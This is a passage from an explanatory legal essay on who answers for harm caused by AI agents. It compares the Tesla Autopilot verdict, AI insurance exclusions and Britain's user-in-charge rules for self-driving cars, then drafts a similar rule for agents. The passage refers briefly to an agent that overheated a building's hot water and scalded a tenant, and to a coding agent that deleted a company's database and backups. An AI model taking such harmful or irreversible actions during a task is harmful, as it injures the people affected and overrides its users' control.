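The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, no camera checked that they were watching the road, and the automatic brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

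In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jurors valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Florida generally uses separate liability in negligence and product cases, and its juries can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million, a figure that Expert Institute confirms. The remaining $86.43 million was the share of McGee, a private motorist who had already settled. The victims were in the same position as the landlord's tenant in the 60% example, but with much larger sums.

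The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and which McGee did not share. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and refused a new trial in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups backed the appeal in July with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that punishing a maker for leaving out further safety technology will discourage it from offering any. The attorneys general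 of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court tripled Tesla's reduced share of the compensation, the cap on punitive damages would be $127.71 million and the total award about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

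The percentages show that a jury can blame a maker for failing to guard against a user's inattention even when the user admits he was careless. A company selling agents cannot assume that such an admission ends the case. The business groups answer that everyone knows drivers must watch the road, an argument that may yet succeed on appeal.

*Benavides* is much weaker evidence about unskilled users. McGee knew how to drive and needed no technical knowledge to see a stop sign. He most resembles a landlord who ignores a tenant's complaint about scalding taps. The jury did not have to decide how much blame belongs to someone who sees a warning but cannot understand it. It would be reasonable to expect that person's share to be well below 67%, but the verdict does not establish one. The jury also did not divide Tesla's 33% between the design and the warnings, so a firm cannot tell from that figure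 whether better wording would have been enough.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The landlord in the worked example was uninsured as well as insolvent. Many English landlords have liability insurance for their buildings, and under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 a victim can claim directly from an insolvent person's insurer. If the landlord were 60% to blame and fully insured, the insurer would pay the tenant 120,000 pounds. The firm and the model company would then pay only their own shares of 30,000 and 50,000 pounds. Insurance can therefore matter more to the tenant than whether liability is separate or joint.

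Many older policies do not mention AI, and insurers call any protection they give against AI risks "silent" cover. A policy that covers accidental injury to tenants should cover a scald whether a caretaker or an agent turned up the heat. But an English business must give its insurer a fair account of the risk when it buys or renews a policy, so a landlord who did not mention that an agent controlled the boiler could face a dispute.

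Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. It defines generative AI as systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An insurer could plausibly apply this definition to the heating agent, because a language model generated the command that raised the temperature. If an old-fashioned control program had made the same mistake, the landlord would still be covered.

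The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a still wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It removes coverage for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Other insurers, including AIG and Great American, asked regulators in 2025 for permission to use their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them. These clauses are optional, and it is unclear how many customers have accepted them, so a user or deployer can only tell whether one applies by reading its own policy.

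Insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that underperform. The same year, the American start-up AIUC began to combine insurance for agents with safety audits. These products mainly serve businesses that build or deploy AI, not a landlord with one block. A policy that pays only if a system falls below its tested performance might also not cover the tenant's injury, because the heating agent cut the bills as intended.

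Cyber insurance is a poor substitute. It often covers the cost of restoring lost data, which could help a company like PocketOS, but some policies cover only losses from malicious attacks, not from an agent deleting its owner's database. Most cyber policies also exclude bodily injury.

Liability policies commonly exclude extra obligations the policyholder has accepted by contract. If the landlord had agreed to indemnify the firm for the firm's own carelessness, the landlord's insurer might pay the landlord's share and refuse the rest.

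The firm is usually the better party to buy the insurance. It has 10,000 customers, so one accident a year the size of the landlord's would cost each of them 25 pounds, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer could also require the firm to install the temperature lock as a condition of cover, which would be hard to arrange with 10,000 separate landlords. But no English statute requires a firm that sells heating agents to insure against the injuries they cause, whereas in Great Britain the insurer of a self-driving car must pay the victim and then recover the money from others.

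## Fixing responsibility in advance: the user-in-charge in British automated-vehicle law

Under negligence law, people learn how much of the blame is theirs only after an accident. For self-driving cars, Britain settles much of the question beforehand. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 determines when the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving, which company is responsible instead, and when that person becomes responsible again. A 2018 statute deals with compensation.

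### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it dropped the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, and its own system waited a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver and the only person in the car, was looking down at a phone.

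The investigators gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers weakly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Her idea is close to Htin's "liability sponge" but also covers who benefits. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a human who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control protects the system and its makers. She developed the idea from older accidents, including the Three Mile Island reactor failure in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

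The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Vasquez was at fault for looking away, but Uber had made her attention almost the only safeguard, and she was the only one the courts punished.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted a clear line

The UK government asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on automated vehicles. They began consulting in November 2018, eight months after the crash. By the time they reported in January 2022, they had received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings.

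In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission say their main reason for protecting the human is the "problem of passivity", the difficulty of staying alert while only watching. They concluded that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems once their eyes and minds have wandered from the road.

A car should therefore either need a driver who pays attention or be safe without one. A widely used scale from the engineering body SAE International includes cars in between, whose users may look away but must react to an evident failure, such as a tyre blowout. French law expects users to respond to emergency vehicles. The commissions rejected both requirements because even attentive drivers often cope badly with a blowout, and a user who is deaf or listening to loud music may not hear a siren.

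Early in the review, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart considered a new offence of failing to avert a risk. Their final, simpler recommendation was that the car must be safe enough even if the user responds only to a transition demand, which is a timed demand from the vehicle for the user to take control.

The commissions also doubted that prosecutions would make automated cars safer. A human driver who stops in a box junction is usually fined. If a car does so while driving itself, the commissions wanted a regulator to ask the company how and why it happened before choosing a sanction, so that the company would correct the software in every car.

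This approach has a political drawback. Some consultation respondents pointed out that the public wants to punish those who kill by bad driving, and there may be nobody in a self-driving car to punish. The Act partly addresses this by creating offences for companies that give false safety information or withhold it, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The protection covers only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would not cover someone like Vasquez, whose car was still being tested, or the driver in *Benavides v Tesla*, who was using Autopilot. Because people may wrongly believe their car qualifies, the Act also restricts how companies advertise unauthorised cars.

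### How a car becomes self-driving in law

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test of the vehicle. The maker must intend a feature of the car to let it travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

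The result depends on the place and the conditions. A car may pass on a dry motorway but fail in a village or in snow.

If a car passes, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise it. The authorisation must specify where and when the feature may operate, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. It takes effect when the government enters it in a public register.

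Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test after it is sold. The government can fine the company, order it to put things right for people who suffered loss, or suspend the authorisation. A single traffic infraction by an authorised car gives the minister grounds to act.

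This scheme deals early with several of the problems in the landlord's case. Before anyone uses the product, the government identifies the responsible company and checks that it has money, and a public register lists the company's name. The tenant and the shop had none of these protections.

### Becoming a user-in-charge

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, deals with the people in the car. Under section 46, someone becomes a user-in-charge when three conditions hold:

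1. The car is an authorised vehicle with a feature authorised for use with a user-in-charge.
2. That feature is switched on.
3. The person is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

In practice, a user-in-charge is whoever sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself, whether or not they own the car or understand its software.

Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of signals and lights. The immunity covers speeding, running a red light, careless driving and dangerous driving.

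The immunity can also continue briefly after the user takes over. The commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street before the user takes the wheel. The user is then committing an offence by driving against the traffic, but the car created the situation. Section 47 protects the user unless their conduct after taking over falls below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

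### When the immunity does not apply

Section 48 lists four exceptions.

- The immunity ends when the car has properly issued a transition demand and the time for responding has run out.
- It does not cover parking offences if the user-in-charge chooses to leave the car where it stopped.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls and charges.
- It does not apply if the user-in-charge deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised places and conditions, or knows that somebody else has done so.

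A car must be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond to a transition demand. If it breaks that requirement and an offence results, the user keeps the immunity despite missing the demand.

The immunity also does not cover the "condition or qualifications of the driver". Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of other laws. They must hold a licence for the vehicle, must not be disqualified and must be within the limits for alcohol and drugs. They must make sure that the car is insured, that children wear seat belts and that any load is secure. After an accident, they must exchange details and report it when the law requires.

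A drunk person in the driving seat therefore commits a drink-driving offence even if the car drives perfectly. But if the car killed someone through its own bad driving, the immunity would cover the much more serious offence of causing death by careless driving while drunk, because the Act treats that as an offence about how a vehicle is driven. The victim's family may find this hard to accept, but it is consistent with punishing people only for what they did, since the person's drunkenness did not affect the steering.

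A user-in-charge who climbs into the back keeps their duties, because they continue to count as the driver until someone else takes over or the feature is off. They also no longer meet the third condition in section 46, so they lose the immunity for what the car does next.

### Proving it, and the new offences

A person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and that no transition demand had expired. In English criminal cases, defendants who have to prove something need only show that it is more likely than not. Under section 51, a user who missed a demand but blames the car for handling the situation unsafely need only produce enough evidence to raise the question. The prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

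Very few motorists could prove any of this from memory. The commissions recommended that cars record the date, time and place whenever the feature switches on or off, the car issues a transition demand, or the car detects a collision. Without these records, motorists would lose much of the protection, because they would bear the burden of proof while the software company held the only good evidence. The landlord faces the same problem, because the building-software firm holds the logs.

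The Act also punishes some decisions that users make before the car drives itself. Section 54 makes it an offence to be the user-in-charge of a car in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the self-driving feature was switched on. An insecure roof load is a likely example. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, rising to five if using the car in that state causes serious injury and to life if it causes death.

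Section 53 makes it an offence to use a car, or let someone else use it, with nobody in a position to control it, unless the car has a feature authorised for that purpose and a licensed company oversees the journey. The penalties are the same. If a group of friends all sit in the back of a car that needs a user-in-charge, whoever is using it commits this offence. A person has a defence if they did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to.

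A no-user-in-charge operator is the company that oversees driverless journeys. Its staff do not have to watch the road, but they must respond when a vehicle breaks down, meets a problem it cannot handle or has a collision. The commissions expected most of these staff to work in remote centres, and warned that operators would need enough staff for days when floods or protests stop many vehicles at once.

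| Duty | Driver | User-in-charge while the car drives itself | Passenger in a vehicle with a licensed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a licence and be fit to drive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay awake in the driving seat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watch the road | Yes | No | No |
| Answer for speeding or careless driving | Yes | No, unless a transition demand has expired | No |
| See to insurance, loads and tolls | Yes | Yes | No; normally the operator or the vehicle's owner |
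| Deal with a problem the vehicle cannot handle | Yes | Yes, after a transition demand | No; the operator does |

### The insurer pays first

The immunity in the 2024 Act covers only offences and penalty charges. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 governs who compensates a victim, and its rules on insurers have been in force since April 2021.

If an insured car causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. The victim has to prove that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Unlike ordinary compulsory motor insurance, this liability also covers the person in the driving seat. The insurer doesn't have to pay for damage to the car itself, and its liability for other property damage is limited to the amount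 that ordinary motor policies must cover, currently £1.2 million.

Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim against anyone else who was liable to that victim. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who was a quarter to blame and whose losses come to £100,000. Under the ordinary rules on shared fault, a court reduces the pedestrian's compensation by a quarter, so the insurer pays £75,000. If the manufacturer's braking software was defective, the insurer can try to recover the £75,000 from the manufacturer.

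The insurer pays the injured person first and then has the difficult argument about software with the manufacturer. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can afford experts and can notice when the same fault recurs. It still needs a legal basis for its claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 should cover software that came with the car, but it is less clear whether it covers an update sent over the internet years later. In their full report, the commissions called the 2018 Act "good enough for now" and recommended reviewing it in the light of experience.

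Users keep some financial responsibility. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. A policy may also exclude the insured person's own injuries if they altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. If a stranger is hurt in the same accident, the insurer must still pay the stranger, but can then recover the money from the policyholder as far as the policy allows.

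This is close to the arrangement the tenant in the heating case needs, because the victim's compensation doesn't depend on how much the user understood. Motorists already had to be insured, so Parliament only had to extend what the policy covers.

### A missed demand on the motorway

Suppose a surveyor is travelling on the M1 in a car authorised to drive itself on motorways, except in heavy rain. When she switches on self-driving, she becomes a user-in-charge. She may answer email on the car's built-in screen, but the law still bans her from using a hand-held phone.

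At 9.25 the car passes a speed camera at 78 mph. The police write to her, she replies that the car was driving itself, and its records confirm this. She has committed no offence. The regulator takes the matter up with the authorised self-driving entity.

At 9.40 the car detects heavy rain ahead. It issues a transition demand by blanking the screen, sounding an alarm and shaking the seat, and gives her ten seconds to take over. She has fallen asleep, which a user-in-charge must not do. The car must keep driving safely and legally for those ten seconds, and she still has her immunity. When the time is up, the car gives another alert and her immunity ends.

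The car slows and stops in the middle lane. Stopping there without need is an offence, and she is now responsible for it. Prosecutors might also consider a charge of careless or, possibly, dangerous driving. Missing the demand is not an offence in itself, so if the car had reached a safe and lawful stopping place, she would have faced no charge for the way it stopped.

Suppose a van swerves to avoid her car and hits the barrier, breaking the van driver's arm. If the feature still counts as switched on, her insurer must pay him under the 2018 Act without proof of fault. If it switched off when the ten seconds ended, he would have to show she was careless, which would be easy, and her ordinary motor cover would pay. The same insurer probably pays in either case.

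The difference matters more to her. If she was hurt too, she could claim for her own injuries under the 2018 Act, though the payment would be reduced because she fell asleep. An ordinary policy would not normally cover a driver's own injuries. The commissions proposed that a feature should count as off once the transition period ends, but the 2024 Act leaves this to each car's authorisation.

If the car braked so hard that the van behind couldn't stop, she could argue that the car had failed to deal safely with her lack of response. If the prosecution couldn't disprove this, she would keep her immunity for any offence that resulted, and the regulator would turn to the company.

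### Is ten seconds enough?

The Act requires the government to set rules ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that users have time to prepare and take control, but it does not fix the length of this transition period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, which has become an informal international benchmark, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A newer draft UN regulation, covering automated driving systems generally, sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the length they choose.

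The commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need. Reviews suggested that ten seconds might be enough, but that the time needed depended on many factors.

Driving-simulator experiments show why it is hard to choose a single time limit for taking back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. Half did so within about four and a half seconds when they had been watching the road, and within about six when they had been reading. But times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so a ten-second limit would be long enough for a typical driver and too short for the slowest.

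Even a user who meets the deadline for taking over could drive badly for the next half a minute. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 70 mph, a car covers about a kilometre in 35 seconds.

Both experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people may react differently than they would on the road. Neither is strong evidence for an exact number, but together they suggest that ten seconds is a minimum.

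The main objection to the British scheme follows from this evidence. The scheme excuses people from watching the road because they do it badly, then makes them fully responsible within seconds of a demand to take over, often because the car has met conditions it cannot handle. On this view, the moral crumple zone still exists but has shrunk to the moments after the demand. People who let the car do most of the driving will also get less practice at driving.

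The Act meets much of this objection through the duties it places on the car and its maker. Any lawful user, including one with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand, so the commissions wanted signals that people can feel as well as see and hear. The car must keep driving safely throughout the period and cope if nobody responds. If the car's earlier behaviour causes an offence after the handover, the user loses protection only by driving carelessly. A court has to judge the user's driving "in the circumstances", which should include having taken over seconds before.

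But this last protection applies only to offences that result from something the car did. If the surveyor had woken, taken the wheel after six seconds and drifted into another lane because she had not yet regained steady control, the ordinary rules for drivers would apply. She might be guilty of careless driving for a lapse that Merat's results suggest is common. A short period of reduced responsibility after every handover would be fairer to her, but it would expose other road users to an unsteady driver who is not held to the normal standard. Longer warnings would protect both her and other road users, and they are a better solution wherever the car can predict the problem, as it often can with weather or a motorway exit.

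The scheme is also weak on sudden illness, because a user-in-charge who has a heart attack cannot respond to a demand to take control. The commissions thought the existing law on medical emergencies at the wheel unsatisfactory and recommended a specific defence for Scotland, but the Act's provisions on users-in-charge do not include one. English defendants would have to rely on general criminal law, which can excuse a person who loses all control of their body.

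### Germany's different line

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017, before the British review began. Under the amended Act, a person who switches on an automated driving function is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over promptly when the system asks them to, or when they recognise (or ought to recognise from obvious circumstances) that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

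A German driver who looks up from a film and sees that snow has covered the lane markings has to act, even if the car has given no warning. A British user-in-charge who saw the same thing and had no warning would be immune if they did nothing and the car then committed an offence.

The German rule has some appeal, since most people would criticise a healthy adult who saw a danger and ignored it. But a duty to act on what one "ought" to recognise lets prosecutors ask, after each crash, whether the user should have looked up sooner. Users who cannot tell in advance how often to look have to go back to monitoring the driving. A duty limited to dangers the user actually saw would avoid most of this difficulty, but a breach would be hard to prove and the rule might encourage users not to look.

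The two countries are closer on compensation. In Germany the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for accidents without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The person at the wheel is presumed careless but can rebut this, for instance by proving they used the system properly.

Since 2021 German law has also allowed cars without a driver in approved areas, under a "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. That supervisor is an individual, whereas the British operator must be an organisation. A remote supervisor watching several vehicles could easily replace the driver as the person nearest to the failure, so the British rule protects better against the problem Elish describes.

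### From statute to road

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make. The government plans to have the scheme fully working in the second half of 2027.

In December 2025 the Department for Transport began a three-month call for evidence on the details of the regulatory framework. Lightwood (2025) said in a written statement to Parliament, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, that the answers would inform secondary legislation and guidance. Much is still undecided for users-in-charge. The department asked whether they need special training, which activities they should be free to do, whether the law should set a minimum transition period, and whether transition demands should vary with the person receiving them.

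The department next consulted on the safety standard. Its draft statement of safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), would require self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Ten principles describe the behaviour expected of the cars, such as anticipating hazards and staying within the limits of their design. The department rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one.

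The draft leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the department intends to cover elsewhere in the rules. That makes administrative sense, but it leaves the riskiest moment for the user without a published standard. The industry body ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a sensible foundation. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the minister can authorise any car, so the immunity has not yet protected anyone.

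Driverless taxis may arrive on British roads before there are many users-in-charge. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that companies testing cars in London hoped to start passenger services by the end of the year, which could make it the first European city with a fully autonomous service. The government grants permits for these services, but Transport for London must consent.

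The committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets, and it heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. These passenger services have no user-in-charge, so they will first test the rules for operators. Evidence on whether ordinary people can take back control in ten seconds will have to come from private cars.

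## Writing a user-in-charge rule for AI agents

British law can excuse the surveyor on the M1 from watching the road because she knows how to drive and can take over when her car signals her to. But if the heating agent handed control of the hot-water system back to the landlord, the landlord would not know what to do.

A legislature that wanted to copy the Automated Vehicles Act for AI agents would have to decide whether a non-expert is more like the Act's user-in-charge or its passenger. The user-in-charge has to be qualified to drive, but a passenger needs no skill if a licensed operator oversees the journey.

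### User-in-charge or passenger?

The argument for treating the landlord as a passenger is that handing over control of the hot-water tank makes nobody safer and only sets when the blame shifts to the landlord. A transition demand makes sense for the surveyor, who can drive in conditions the car cannot manage. If the landlord is a passenger, the building-software firm would need a licence to run its agent for lay customers, and qualified staff to step in when the agent met a problem it could not solve.

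The firm may be able to afford the staff. Suppose each of its 10,000 buildings raises two questions a year that need an engineer. An engineer who answers 20 a day, 220 days a year, can answer 4,400, so the firm needs five engineers. At 60,000 pounds each, they would cost 30 pounds a year per building, a tenth of the price of one visit to the landlord's building. Some questions, such as those about the condition of an old pipe joint, would still need a visit.

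But the landlord does much more than a passenger. The landlord chose the building, holds the keys, hears the tenants' complaints and can switch the system off. The landlord could have duties to insure the block, pass on complaints and run a tap after a change to the system, just as the user-in-charge must see to a vehicle's insurance and load. A passenger would have no reason to do these things, and a remote operator could not run the tap.

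A sensible test is what the person could safely do if the agent stopped halfway. A heating engineer could finish the job, so she resembles a user-in-charge. The landlord could not, and is closer to a passenger with a few duties that any adult can perform. The role depends on the task, so a barrister is a user-in-charge when an agent drafts a contract but a passenger when it redesigns a house's wiring.

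No firm can test every customer's skill before every task. A simpler method would be to follow the Act, under which each car's authorisation states whether its self-driving feature needs a user-in-charge. An agent's authorisation could similarly state whether the agent needs a skilled user. The firm might then sell engineers a version that refers technical decisions to them, and sell landlords a version that refers those decisions to the firm's own staff.

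### Interface's five levels of autonomy

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief from the think tank interface, use the British vehicle laws to propose a scale for agents, from simple ones at level 1 to fully autonomous ones at level 5. An agent's level depends on how narrow its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. As the user's control falls, responsibility moves to the "developer", the brief's term for everyone who builds the model or the software around it.

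| Level | What the agent does | Who mainly answers for harm | What a heating agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A few narrow tasks under close oversight | The user | At level 1, switch on at an hour the landlord sets; at level 2, suggest a cheaper hour |
| 3 | More tasks, but still a limited range | Responsibility begins to move to the developer | Plan the week's heating and ask before each change |
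| 4 | Broad goals, with built-in checks such as approval of plans | Responsibility moves further | Pursue a savings target within a plan the landlord approved |
| 5 | Major open-ended tasks with very little human input | Mostly the developer, perhaps under strict liability | Receive the order "cut the costs" and use any control it can reach |

The landlord's agent was near level 5, so the scale would place most of the responsibility on the firm and the model company. Under the brief, the landlord would still keep some of it. Soder and colleagues warn of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. If less control always meant less liability, a careless person could choose the most autonomous agent on the market and expect to owe nothing. Governments also do not authorise agents the way Britain will authorise self-driving cars, so under the brief users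 should take care in choosing one.

The scale is more useful to a judge than to a legislator. A judge can find that a user owed less care than at level 3, but a statutory protection must either apply or not. The 2024 Act doesn't help draw that line because it has no levels, only a test that a car passes or fails. The brief is also inconsistent about where responsibility shifts. In its summary, responsibility starts to move at level 3, but a later rule of thumb leaves it with the user at levels 1 to 3. That rule of thumb relies on the statement that British users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, which is nearly the opposite of what the Act provides.

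The scale measures how much control the product leaves to the user, but a non-expert may be unable to exercise that control. If the firm adds an approval prompt before every change, the agent drops from level 5 to about level 3, and much of the responsibility returns to a landlord who cannot tell what "set DHW max = 75" means. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, so a company could shed liability by adding a safeguard that rarely works.

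Soder and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want developers to ask how a "reasonable average person" would interact with the system, and to add safeguards where human oversight is likely to fail. A statute could say that an approval prompt lowers an agent's autonomy level only if an average user of that product could understand the question. Someone would still have to measure autonomy, which the brief calls an open research problem. Claude Code can switch from deciding for itself to asking the user within a single session, so the level would have to be determined from the log of the moment when the harm happened.

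### What the rule would have to contain

The user-in-charge's immunity covers only criminal offences, but the landlord mainly fears a claim for damages. A rule for agents would therefore have to protect the user from civil claims about how the agent did its work, which would be fair only if somebody else compensated the tenant.

**Authorised tasks.** The authority could approve goals, such as "manage the heating of a block of flats", or actions, such as "change room temperatures between 16 and 22 degrees". Actions are easier to test. It would also have to choose between examining products itself and relying on private certifiers. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), would use certifiers. CyberScoop reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would certify independent bodies to vet the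 companies that sell agents. These checks would cover privacy, data security and acting in the user's interest, so an agent could pass them without being competent to manage heating.

Agents without authorisation could still be legal, with their users remaining under the ordinary law of negligence. This would give companies that sell to lay people a reason to apply for authorisation.

**A named responsible company.** This could be the firm that sells the product or the company that trained the model. The seller is the better choice for the heating agent, because it decided what the agent could access and can recover money from its suppliers by contract. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes a public registry of trusted agents in its summary of the draft bill. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that a provider's duties to its user would override any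 contract to the contrary. A British rule would need the same protection, or an indemnity clause could take away the landlord's rights under the statute.

**A handover request should be one that a lay person can act on.** "Take over the hot-water system" is useless to the landlord. A useful request might read: "I can't tell whether your taps mix in cold water. I will keep the tank at 60 degrees unless a heating engineer confirms that it can go higher." The law also has to decide how to treat silence. This is easier for agents than for cars, because a car at 70 mph must do something within seconds, while a boiler can stay as it is for a week. For most tasks, the rule could forbid the agent to treat silence as consent, which would largely remove the argument about ten-second deadlines.

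**A safe stop.** Switching off the heating agent would leave the tank at 75 degrees. A safe stop would have to return the system to the last settings an engineer approved, or to a fixed safe limit. A coding agent would need a backup that it cannot delete. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, so a rule that merely required backups would not have saved its data.

Compensating victims before anyone settles fault would require a new insurance scheme, because agents have no equivalent of compulsory motor insurance for Parliament to extend. The government could require the user to insure, as it does with cars, or the company that provides the agent, which already knows who its customers are and can add the premium to the price. It would also have to decide which losses to cover. Covering injury and property damage would compensate the tenant and the shop. Covering lost data as well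 would help customers like Jason Lemkin, but insurers would need a way to price losses that could range from one spreadsheet to a whole business.

A strict limit on marketing claims would ban phrases such as "no engineer needed" unless the authorisation covers unskilled users. A milder limit would allow such claims but stop a company from blaming users who relied on them, such as landlords it had told not to hire an engineer.

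Users should lose protection for deliberate misuse and for tampering, which must include lying to the agent. A landlord who cites a made-up engineer to unlock the hot-water control has defeated the safeguard, just as a motorist does by disabling a sensor. It is harder to decide whether users should also lose protection for interference they didn't recognise but ought to have. The 2024 Act penalises only deliberate or knowing interference. A landlord who pastes in a "money-saving prompt" from an internet forum might disable a limit without realising it. A test of actual knowledge would protect that landlord, which seems fair if the product could have refused the prompt.

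The landlord would also need the records to prove any of this. If the company failed to produce its log, a court could presume that the user had kept to the rules. With that presumption, the central provision might be short:

> A person who gives an authorised agent a task within its authorisation is not liable for how the agent carries it out, unless they deliberately misused the agent, knowingly defeated one of its limits, or ignored a request that the intended user could have understood and followed. The responsible company must compensate anyone injured and may then recover from others at fault.

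### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

An automated car only has to drive, so engineers can test it on a motorway in the rain and compare it with a careful and competent driver. An agent told to "sort out the building" might buy electricity, write to tenants or cancel a maintenance contract, and no test could cover every way it might carry out the instruction. Approving each action separately reduces the problem, but a harmful plan can consist of acceptable steps. For example, an agent could keep every room within the approved temperature range and still leave a sick tenant too cold by choosing 16 degrees.

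The rule therefore suits products with a fixed purpose, such as the firm's heating agent, much better than general-purpose assistants. Parliament could start with a few dangerous and well-understood tasks, as Britain is starting with authorised self-driving features on particular roads, and leave the rest to negligence law.

Driving also has a licence that nearly every user-in-charge already holds. Nobody issues a general licence to direct agents, and one would be of little use, because learning to write good instructions doesn't teach a person plumbing. Some trades have registers, such as the Gas Safe Register, which a business in Great Britain must be on to work on gas boilers. An agent could refer questions to people on such a register, but no comparable register exists for designing a spreadsheet or organising a company's files.

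The Act can require a car to drive "legally" because traffic law is a fairly compact set of rules. The heating agent could break housing law, data protection law or a lease, which might differ between flats. A regulator could list the rules most relevant to each approved task but could not promise that the agent obeyed all the others, so the company rather than the user would have to bear the risk of the agent breaking an unlisted rule.

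A car can usually avoid further harm by stopping, but an agent that has published patients' records cannot take them back from the people who copied them, and it cannot unsend an email that someone has read. A transition demand is useless in such cases, whoever receives it. The law would have to require a delay, a trial run on copied data or a second person's consent before any irreversible step. Those precautions would make agents slower, which customers who bought one for its speed may resent.

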